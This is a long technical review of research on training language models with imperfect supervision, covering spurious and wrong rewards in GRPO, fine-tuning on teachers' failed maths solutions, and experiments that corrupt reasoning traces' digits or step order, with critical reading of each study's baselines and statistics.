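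A student can also do worse than its weak supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this often happens when the data differ from what the models have seen before. A perfect copy would score the same as its supervisor, so the student must be adding errors of its own. To address this, they trained the student on a weighted mixture of several supervisors and learned the weights during the same training. Their method gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and outperformed other methods by over 30% on the shifted tasks, but it requires several supervisors whose errors differ.

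### When only the reward is wrong

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own traces and the supervisor only scores them. For maths, a program typically gives a trace a reward of 1 if its final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of traces for each problem and computes each trace's advantage:

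$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the trace's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If 4 of 16 traces match the key, each of those 4 has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other 12 has about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the 4 matching traces more likely and those in the other 12 less likely.

In GRPO, a wrong answer key can therefore only strengthen mistakes that the student already makes. If no sampled trace reaches the key's wrong answer, all the rewards are equal and the student learns nothing from that problem. Supervised fine-tuning on a wrong trace works differently, because the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability change it the most.

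In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward rules. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| A trace earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
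| its answer matches a wrong answer that the model itself produced | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss has no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do better. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions. It was right on 60.9% of the problems where it did this and 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

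When the researchers withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, the formatting reward no longer helped. But rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code was not the only cause of the improvement. The researchers suggest many of the wrong answers were close to correct ones, so the traces behind them contained mostly sound reasoning. To earn the reward, the model also had to give its answer in a form the program could read.

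### Why a random reward can have any effect

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from coin-toss rewards mainly to *clipping*, which limits how much training can change a token's probability before the next round of sampling. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because the average advantage is zero. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of clipping with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 hits the limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which a probability can't reach, so clipping never restricts its increases. Over many random updates, the student becomes more likely to do what it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance.

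Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation, and the mechanism remains unsettled. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the student anything directly. In their account, clipping makes the student's outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so these gains may not be specific to Qwen's maths models.

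Memorised test questions are another possible cause. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen completed none of the problems exactly on a test published after the model's release. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, while random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain. Rewarding only inaccurate answers quickly destroyed its performance.

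The starting score of 49.4% was also misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format, which the Qwen model had not been trained to use, greatly reduced its accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

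### When wrong rewards do harm

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 of a random sample of 20 were actually correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program did not recognise the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set with GPT-5 models, reviewed samples by hand, and removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

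They trained the same Qwen model on this cleaned set of errors. Its accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and it did no better than a model rewarded only for formatting. With one attempt per problem, its average accuracy across their benchmarks was still higher than the untrained model's. With more attempts, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's.

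These results conflict less with the earlier ones than the two papers' titles suggest. Shao and colleagues mainly compared their students with an untrained model whose score was artificially low, while Zhu and Kang mainly compared theirs with students trained on correct answers. A student can do better than the untrained model and still do worse than one trained on correct answers. The mislabelled "errors" narrowed the difference further, because about a sixth of the rewards in the earlier experiment were for correct answers.

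The two papers also mean different things by random supervision. One rewards answers by coin toss, so right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer in the key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and rewarded a trace only if it reached that number. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 percentage points below the untrained model's. Few traces would match such a number, and those that did would usually be wrong, so the rewards would mostly strengthen bad reasoning.

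Results also depend on the model and task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic task. A reward that provides little information about correctness can help when the student's most likely behaviour is already good, as with Qwen's use of Python, but will do harm when it is not.

Zhu and Kang trained the student on wrong answers taken from the same model's earlier mistakes. Their training records show that its average reward was 149% higher than when it trained on correct answers. The student found its old mistakes much more easily than the right solutions, and it settled on them sooner. This is close to direct evidence of copying, although the student was copying itself. Wrong answers from a different supervisor would have less effect wherever the student rarely makes the same mistakes.

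Zhu and Kang also studied real errors by human annotators in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected the 372 (62%) that were wrong. Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters all scored lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones, by 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points.

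## Training on solutions that end in a wrong answer

Fine-tuning on a teacher's failed solutions trains the student to imitate every step that led to the wrong answer, whereas a student trained with wrong rewards still writes its own reasoning. Researchers have tested this by sorting a teacher's solutions by final answer, then training one copy of a student on the successes and another on the failures. In most of these experiments, the copy trained on failures became more accurate than it was before training. If it had learned to reproduce its training text in full, it would have gotten nearly every problem wrong. The main studies report only accuracy, so they can show that a student did not copy everything, but not which errors it copied.

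### Teachers smaller than their students

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used small Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to write long solutions through reinforcement learning as teachers. Each teacher wrote one solution to each of the harder training problems in MATH, always choosing its most likely next token. The researchers built three datasets: all the solutions, only those with a correct final answer, and only those with a wrong one. They fine-tuned larger students on each dataset and averaged their accuracy over five tests of maths and science.

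| Student and teacher (parameters) | Teacher | Student before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, taught by 1.5 billion | 30.9% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14 billion, taught by 7 billion | 50.5% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32 billion, taught by 14 billion | 54.7% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

The smallest student was trained only on solutions with wrong answers, yet it finished 13 points above both its starting score and its teacher's score. The other two students scored about the same as their teachers. In every row, though, removing the wrong solutions from the full dataset raised the average score, so solutions that helped when used alone lowered scores when mixed with correct ones.

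The smallest student averaged 43.8% after training on failures alone and 45.6% after training on the full dataset, although Yuan and colleagues write that it did better on failures alone. The order reverses without AMC, one of the five tests, which has only 40 questions. Failures then average 44.1% and the full dataset 43.8%, while the correct solutions stay ahead at 47.8%.

The teachers in the table were small, but each was at least as accurate as its student before training. The students were stronger only in the accuracy they could reach with training. Reinforcement learning, with no teacher, raised the 7-billion-parameter student from 60.2% to 80.2% on MATH-500. With 80.2% as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered on MATH-500 was 94% for training on the correct solutions, 58% for all solutions and 53% for the wrong ones.

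A teacher with half a billion parameters was clearly weaker than the same student, solving only 32.2% of MATH-500. Training on all of this teacher's solutions lowered the student's accuracy from 60.2% to 52.0%, still 20 points above the teacher's. Training only on the correct solutions raised the student's accuracy to 69.2%. Compared with training on all solutions, filtering by answer therefore raised accuracy by 17 points with this teacher, 8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and 0.2 points when the 14-billion-parameter teacher trained the largest student.

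In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) argued that strong models overfit a weak teacher's errors. They trained the teacher, Gemma-2b, on correct solutions to half of a dataset's training problems, then had it write solutions to the other half. They trained the student, Llama2-70b, on all the solutions the teacher wrote. On MATH, the student solved 10.0% of the test problems, fewer than the teacher's 11.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student solved about 29%, close to the teacher's 25.2%.

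The student could already do much better on GSM8K without training. It solved 56.5% of the problems when Yang and colleagues put four of the teacher's solutions, unchecked, in its prompt as examples. They then kept only the problems on which the teacher's answer matched the answer the student gave with such a prompt. Two different models that reach the same number are more likely to be right. The best student after this selection solved 60.1%, and the selection required no answer key, which a weak supervisor may not have.

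Gemma-2b was a much worse teacher than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 59.0% of MATH-500. Gemma-2b's solutions may also have been too short. In one example from the paper, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak teacher overlooked "twice" and wrote only that 10 + 5 = 15. A student that imitates this solution learns both to misread the question and to skip the working, and either habit would lower its accuracy.

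### Teachers larger than their students

Chandra and colleagues studied the more common arrangement, in which a large model teaches a smaller one. Their main teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempted each training problem 64 times. From these attempts, they took one correct and one wrong solution to each problem where possible. They also trained students on human-written solutions, except for Countdown, which has none. In Countdown, a model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86.

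| Task | Student | Untrained, four examples in the prompt | Human-written | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6% | none | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | none | 21% | 38% |

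On GSM8K, training on the teacher's wrong solutions helped the students far more than training on correct human solutions, and about as much as training on the teacher's correct ones. On MATH-500, the advantage over human solutions was much smaller. On Countdown, where the students solved nothing before training unless they had examples in the prompt, wrong solutions led to only about half the accuracy that correct ones did. The teacher's failed attempts also beat human solutions on short Python programming tasks, where the Gemma student scored 26% after training on the teacher's failing programs, 22% after training on human-written programs and 29% after training on the teacher's working programs.

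Each trained student's score is its best at any point in training, measured on the test questions themselves. This favours a student whose accuracy fluctuates, which has more chances of a lucky peak. Averaged over training, the Llama student scored 15% on MATH-500 with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions, which reverses the order in the table. On GSM8K, wrong-answer traces still scored higher after averaging, at 49% against 25%. For the smaller Gemma student on MATH-500, the researchers repeated training with five random seeds. The mean best scores were 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with correct-answer traces, each with a standard deviation below one point.

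Another student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not improve on MATH-500 after training on wrong-answer traces. It solved 53% of the problems before training, and its best score was 53% with those traces and 56% with human solutions.

### Better results on other subjects

In the experiments above, training on wrong solutions rarely worked better than training on correct ones from the same teacher. Tian and colleagues found a large exception when they tested students on subjects outside the training data. They collected about 3,600 correct and 3,600 wrong solutions to maths problems from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and trained students on each group for 20 passes through the data.

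On maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student averaged 53.5% whether it was trained on the failures or the successes. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, it averaged 66.2% after training on the failures and 51.4% after training on the successes. Across five students, training on the failures produced scores that were on average 12.0 points higher on these tests and 4.1 points higher on tests of planning and medicine.

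Tian and colleagues attribute the result to the greater variety of wrong solutions, which take a student longer to fit and make it less likely to memorise a few templates. The 7-billion-parameter student's scores over time are consistent with this. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 61.0% after both five and twenty passes through the correct solutions, but rose from 62.6% to 73.1% between the same two points with the wrong ones. Students trained on wrong solutions also wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, and their token probabilities were more spread out.

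Training on wrong solutions did not always improve general knowledge, however. With Llama-3.1-8B, it only lowered the MMLU score less than training on correct solutions did. The model scored 66.5% before this training, 62.1% after training on the wrong maths solutions and 42.0% after training on the correct ones.

A more serious problem is that most of the "wrong" maths solutions may have been right. Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify the error in each one. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 solutions (71%) in a category that their instructions define as cases where the reference answer is wrong or the checking program misread a correct answer. The classifier may have made mistakes, but its result is hard to ignore. In the earlier experiments with wrong rewards, Zhu and Kang found the same fault in about a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers.

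Tian and colleagues also trained students on solutions to MMLU questions, where the suspect category was much smaller, at 23%. Training on the failed solutions gave an average lead of only 2.0 points on maths tests, and no lead for the two largest students. If errors caused the benefit, it should have been larger with the MMLU solutions, which contained more genuine errors. The two datasets also differ in subject and size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

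An equal mixture of right and wrong maths solutions gave the 7-billion-parameter student an average of 65.6% on the general tests, almost the same as training on wrong solutions alone. When the researchers gave more weight to examples the student was learning slowly, without using the right and wrong labels, the average rose to 67.3%. The results suggest that correct solutions to these problems were too easy to fit, and that adding harder solutions, whether right or wrong, would have helped.

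The benefit may also be hard to reproduce in models that have already had reinforcement learning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with others, including fine-tuning on wrong solutions, following Tian and colleagues. It reports that only its own method improved on reinforcement learning for all three models tested. That method trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions, then uses preference optimization to teach the student to favour a correct solution over a wrong one.

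Yang and colleagues used their weak teacher's suspected failures in a similar way. On GSM8K this raised Llama2-70b's accuracy from 56.0% to 64.5%. On MATH one version of the method helped slightly and another reduced accuracy, probably because the student was less reliable at judging which solutions were wrong. In both studies the student learns to avoid the wrong solutions, so the gains do not show that imitating wrong solutions helps.

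### How much of a failed solution is wrong

One explanation for why imitation helps is that most steps in a failed solution are still correct. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, the teacher gets three of four steps right. Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, one bag tears, and half its sugar falls out. The teacher correctly works out that each bag held 6 kilos and the torn one now holds 3. It then counts the other three bags as holding 3 kilos each instead of 6, and answers 12 instead of 21.

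Sometimes a single early mistake makes the answer wrong without affecting the method. In one failed solution from Tian and colleagues, a model reads a distance graph at twice its true scale, then correctly calculates an average speed from the wrong distance, giving 64 miles per hour instead of 32. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a teacher model reduces a difficult counting problem to adding the last digits of ten powers. It gives the last digit of $5^{10}$ as 0 instead of 5, so its final answer is off by 5. A student model trained on this teacher's solutions uses the same approach on the problem and gets the arithmetic right.

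These are chosen examples, and there is little systematic evidence. Chandra and colleagues checked ten Gemma failures by hand and found only minor faults in six. They also read ten failures from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found only minor faults in seven.

For a stronger test, Chandra and colleagues removed the correct steps by asking the same Gemma teacher to write solutions in which every step used invented formulas and bad reasoning. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 lemons instead of 3. They mixed such solutions with correct-answer traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

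| Training data | Best accuracy on MATH-500 | Student's loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Teacher's correct-answer traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| Teacher's ordinary failures | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% wholly flawed, 75% correct-answer | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

The student scored 6 points higher than it did with human solutions when none of its training traces were wholly flawed, and 9 points lower when all of them were. Training only on wholly flawed traces made the student worse than it was before training, when it solved 12% of problems without examples in its prompt.

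Training on ordinary failures worked about as well as training on the mixture with 25% wholly flawed traces. Four of the ten failures checked by hand were fundamentally flawed, so one would expect a result of about 16%. The actual result was 19%, which is reasonable agreement for a sample of ten. Natural failures are probably also less harmful than invented formulas. They go wrong in a different way on each problem, whereas the invented solutions all add irrelevant operations, a pattern a student can learn. The training objective predicts this difference between scattered and systematic errors.

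### Harder problems, longer solutions and more data

Sorting solutions by final answer also sorts the problems by difficulty. A teacher that attempts each problem once will succeed mostly on the easy ones and fail mostly on the hard ones. A student trained on the failures therefore sees different, mostly harder problems than one trained on the successes, and any benefit of the failures could come from the problems rather than the wrong solutions.

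Chandra and colleagues tried to pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which partly controls for difficulty. On MATH, where they had thousands of each, the Gemma student did better when trained on the correct ones. On GSM8K the teacher seldom failed, so they used 594 wrong solutions and a random 594 of its 6,913 correct ones. The wrong solutions came from problems the teacher had failed at least once, while most of the correct ones probably did not. GSM8K was also the main task on which both students did better with wrong solutions than with correct ones. The lead was only one or two points, too small to prove that difficulty caused it, but harder problems would produce a lead in the same direction.

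Wrong solutions may also be longer than correct ones. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a reasoning model on its own solutions to 1,000 hard problems, mainly to make it reason more briefly. The researchers had shortened many of the solutions before training. They then repeated the training with only the 421 solutions that reached correct answers.

| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
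|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 solutions | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 correct solutions | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the process of reasoning matters more than its outcome. But the full dataset had more than twice as many examples as the filtered one, and filtering removed most of the long solutions to hard problems. The standard deviation of solution length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the filtered one. Each test also had only 30 problems, and the model trained on the full set solved two more than the other on the first test and six more on the second. Both trained versions solved far fewer problems on the first test than the model did before this training.

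It is also unclear whether the training examples ended in wrong answers. Fan and colleagues' formula for constructing an example puts the correct answer after the reasoning. If they applied it to the failures, the student saw unsuccessful reasoning followed by a right answer, unlike in the other experiments.

The amount of data cannot explain the other studies' results. Yuan and colleagues' filtered datasets were smaller than the unfiltered ones but produced better students. Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and Chandra and colleagues tried to match either the number of examples or the amount of training.

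Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. After training on all of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student wrote an average of 1,546 tokens on AMC problems, up from 883. Longer answers give a model more room to work through each step, and a student can learn to write them as easily from incorrect solutions as from correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues also compared teachers with and without reinforcement learning. A student trained on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning solved 71.2% of MATH-500. A student of a 32-billion-parameter teacher without it solved 67.2%, although the larger teacher was more accurate on AMC (42.5% against 27.5%). The researchers attribute the first student's higher score to the small teacher's explicit reasoning. The small teacher's solutions were probably longer too,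 since reinforcement learning nearly doubled the length of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers, from 600 to 1,121 tokens. Tian and colleagues discarded solutions longer than 8,192 tokens, which limits differences in length but does not remove them.

To separate these causes, an experiment would need to pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem, keep their lengths similar, and check that the wrong ones were really wrong. None of these experiments does all three.

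### Familiar style

Chandra and colleagues emphasize another explanation, that student models learn more easily from text resembling their own. The losses in their mixing experiment support part of this explanation. Gemma-2-2B's initial loss was 0.86 on human solutions and less than 0.60 on everything the larger Gemma model had written, so the larger model's text was much easier for it to predict.

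To test the idea, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the logic. Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% it reached with the teacher's own correct solutions. But paraphrasing made the text only slightly more familiar to the student, whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, fell by 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrases may have helped for other reasons, such as explaining the steps more fully.

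Style alone clearly does not explain the results. The student found the wholly flawed traces as easy to predict as the correct ones, but training on them led to 8% accuracy, compared with 23% for the correct ones. Traces that the student wrote should be the most familiar to it. But when Gemma-2-2B trained on its own wrong solutions, its best score was 15%, below the 17% from human solutions and the 19% from the larger model's wrong solutions. Training on its own correct solutions gave 19%.

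Fan and colleagues also found that a model learned better from its own solutions than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. With their shortening method, training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave scores of 43.3% on AIME and 26.7% on HMMT, compared with 50.0% and 53.3% for the model's own solutions. However, ordinary fine-tuning on another set of external solutions gave 46.6% and 50.0%, one problem fewer on each test than with the model's own. Familiar style probably explains much of why a model's failures can be better training data than correct human solutions, but not why a student can learn from failures without picking up their mistakes.

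### Abilities the student already had

The best explanation for why training on failed solutions can still help is elicitation. A student that can already do the mathematics may only need to learn to write out its steps and give an answer in the expected form, and a failed solution can demonstrate both. The student then uses what it already knows to do the arithmetic correctly, especially when the teacher's mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

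Some of the improvement almost certainly came from learning the answer format. Before training, Yuan and colleagues' student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 14.1% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where random guessing would give 25%. After training on wrong maths solutions, it scored 35.9%. As with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, much of that rise may have come from learning the format. The same Qwen model also improved when researchers rewarded its answers by coin toss.

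Examples in a prompt can also show what a student can already do. Four examples raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH-500 from 12% to 17% without training. Training on solutions with wrong answers brought it only 2 points higher. The difference was much larger on GSM8K, where the Llama student scored 39% with the prompt and 59% after training. Even there, training more plausibly drew out existing ability than taught something new, because the student had seen only 594 solutions, all ending in a wrong answer.

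Training that elicits a student's existing ability does not guarantee that the student will discard errors. Llama2-70b could solve more than half of the GSM8K problems when prompted, but only 29% after training on all of its weak teacher's solutions. Fine-tuning can suppress an ability as well as bring it out, and the risk appears greatest when most of the teacher's solutions are wrong or omit the working.

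Students should also benefit less from failed traces when they have little existing ability for training to bring out. The Countdown results fit this, since correct traces were about twice as useful as failed ones there and equally useful on GSM8K. But Countdown failures are also less informative. In one, the teacher tries to make 57 and ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. The researchers kept only failures whose final answer followed the rules of the game, so a student could learn from them how to lay out a legal attempt but would never see a search that reached the target.

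## Damaging correct traces on purpose: wrong content against broken structure

Comparing a teacher's failed traces with its successful ones cannot isolate the effect of the errors, because the traces also differ in other ways. Researchers can isolate it better by damaging correct traces in one chosen way. The problems then stay the same, and the researchers know what is wrong with each trace.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations: Structure, not content, is what matters!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a large set of these experiments. The paper distinguishes the *content* of a trace from its *structure*. Content is what each step contains, such as its numbers, its answer or words like "wait". Structure is how the steps fit together, including where checks and changes of approach occur.

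### One kind of damage at a time

Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct maths traces from a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long reasoning traces with a lot of checking and backtracking. They damaged the traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version. Both models have 32 billion parameters.

To damage the content, the researchers replaced some or all of the digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". They also trained a student on about 4,600 of the teacher's natural failures, which are not damaged copies of the correct traces.

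To damage the structure, they first had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked a result or changed direction, so a step can be a whole attempt at a problem rather than one line of arithmetic. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from correct traces for other problems, which they call insertion.

The averages below cover MATH-500, OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad problems) and two American school competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

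| Training traces | Average of four tests | OlympiadBench | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2% (printed as 56.7%) | 47.6% | 5 |
| Correct | 66.3% | 58.5% | 12 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% | 56.1% | 9 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 55.0% | 11 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 54.8% | 9 |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% | 54.4% | 10 |
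| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 49.1% | 7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 45.4% | 4 |
| All steps inserted from other problems | 44.5% | 41.1% | 3 |

Li and colleagues give the untrained student's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%, a figure that also appears elsewhere in their paper. Training on shuffled traces seems to have done slight harm if the baseline is 56.7%, but it still helped a little if the baseline is 54.2%.

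Training on intact traces raised the student's average score by 12 points. Training on natural failures produced almost three-quarters of this gain, and training on traces with 70% of the digits replaced produced about two-thirds. Shuffling all the steps reduced the gain to less than a fifth of its original size. Deleting or inserting steps made the student worse than it was before training.

The student's tolerance of wrong content ended abruptly. When every digit was random, it scored only 2.7%, even though the words, the order of the steps and the backtracking were intact. The earlier calculation from the training loss shows that the correct digit is still the most likely one at 70% replacement, but at 100% the traces contain no information about it. The low score also shows that the student did not fall back on the arithmetic it knew before training. So structure alone is not enough,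 and the subtitle's claim holds only while the student can recover the correct content.

### How reliable the differences are

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points in the four-test average. Li and colleagues stress that replacing half the digits lowered the AIME score by only 3.3 points, but that is a single problem. Most of the 3.2-point gap in average score between correct and wrong-answer traces comes from three AIME problems. If each problem on AIME and the 40-question AMC is treated as an independent trial, chance variation on these two tests alone gives the average a standard error of nearly 3 points.

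The researchers also trained each student only once, according to the conference version of their paper, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. The keyword-removal results suggest how much scores can vary for no clear reason. The average was 62.3% with a fifth of the keyword sentences removed, 65.9% with half removed and 63.0% with all removed. Differences of this size are weak evidence about which kinds of content matter.

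The gap between heavy structural damage and moderate content damage is more reliable, because it also appears on the two larger tests. On MATH-500, the student scored 85.6% after training on traces with 70% of the digits replaced, 81.8% with all the steps shuffled, 79.2% with all deleted and 77.0% with all inserted. The scores on OlympiadBench fall in the same order.

However, the amounts of damage are hard to compare, because it isn't obvious how many shuffled steps equal a given share of wrong digits. When Li and colleagues altered only a third of the steps, the averages were 62.3% for both shuffling and deletion and 63.7% for insertion, no worse than the 62.0% with 70% of the digits replaced. Structural damage was clearly more harmful only when it affected two-thirds or more of the steps. The conference version drops the subtitle, and according to its abstract, students still improve significantly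 with wrong content but improve less, or get worse, with broken structure.

Before training, the student could already solve 84.8% of MATH-500 and 67.5% of AMC. In a related experiment on OlympiadBench, Li and colleagues gave the untrained student several attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. It needed between 2 and 16 attempts to match a trained student's score, which suggests that training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. The student didn't need the traces to teach it arithmetic, so its tolerance of wrong digits is less surprising.

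A weaker student may tolerate less corruption. The one-billion-parameter student in Misra and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy steadily as more of its training examples were corrupt, and in the worst case it scored almost zero. Size is not the only difference between the experiments, because the planted errors here also followed patterns and usually carried forward into later steps. After reinforcement learning with correct answers, though, even the worst version was within 2 points of the student that had started from correct traces.

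### What the damage left intact

Each of QwQ's traces has a long section of thoughts followed by a solution with a step-by-step explanation. The structural damage affected only the thoughts, so even the student whose traces had every step of the thoughts deleted was still trained on a complete, correct solution to every problem.

The digit corruption probably affected the solutions too. Li and colleagues write that they replaced "each digit" in the correct samples, and mention no exception for the solutions. The collapse at 100% supports this reading. A student trained on the intact solutions alone averaged 49.5%, so one trained on the same solutions preceded by garbled thoughts should have scored above 2.7%.

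Shuffling did more harm than replacing 70% of the digits, even though every shuffled trace still ended with a correct solution. That difference makes the comparison uneven, but it strengthens the researchers' claim.

Deletion is less convincing evidence because it also made the traces much shorter. After training on intact traces, the student wrote an average of 13,088 tokens per AIME problem. After training on traces with every step deleted, it wrote 620, fewer than the 825 it had written before any training. Li and colleagues also trained a student on the ordinary short solutions in NuminaMath, the dataset their problems came from. That student's four scores averaged 43.8%, lower than after any of the structural damage. These solutions had not been cut up or rearranged, so the shortness of the traces may be enough to explain the deletion result.

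Shuffling avoids this problem, because the student trained on shuffled traces wrote 18,054 tokens per AIME problem, more than after training on intact traces. Insertion also avoids it when only two-thirds of the steps come from other problems. The student then wrote 12,864 tokens per AIME problem, almost as many as after training on intact traces, but its average score was only 52.0%.

### Steps that need each other's results

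Reordering the steps also changes which numbers each one can use. Suppose the trace for the baker's rolls reads, "24 − 9 = 15 rolls left. 4 × 6 = 24 rolls in all." Both calculations are correct, but the first uses 24 before the trace has worked it out. A student trained on many such traces learns to write numbers without first writing out the calculations that produce them, so it has to guess them or work them out without writing anything down. Inserted steps may use numbers from another problem, which no calculation in this one would produce.

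Shuffling and insertion therefore damage content too, if content includes whether a step's numbers follow from earlier steps. Replacing digits at random only partly breaks this link. Suppose the same digit appears in two steps, and each copy has a 70% chance of being replaced with a random digit. The two copies still match 18% of the time, while the second copy takes each of the other nine values only 9% of the time. A student can still learn that later steps reuse earlier results.

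An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by swapping only steps that do not use each other's results, such as two independent attempts at the same problem. This should do about as much harm as ordinary shuffling if order matters in itself, but much less if the harm comes from missing results.

Students also reproduced the structural damage in their own responses. After training on shuffled traces, over 92% of the student's responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The way the experiment cut traces into steps would produce about this rate, because most steps after the first would begin with such a phrase. A shuffled trace of twelve steps would therefore open with one about eleven times in twelve, or 92% of the time. Students trained on inserted steps announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1" and proposed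 a different approach before trying any.

These false starts are a systematic error, because almost every shuffled trace begins in the middle of an argument. The random digits follow no pattern, so the experiments compare systematic with random damage as well as structure with content. Li and colleagues did not test systematic damage to content, such as replacing every 7 with a 3.

Order matters much less when a model only has to read a finished trace, because it can find a result anywhere in the text, whereas a model writing a trace can use only what it has already written. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could extract the answer from altered traces without further training. Reordering the lines made almost no difference, and removing all the ordinary language lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. With both changes together, accuracy was still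 83%. The models did need the numbers and the stated answer.

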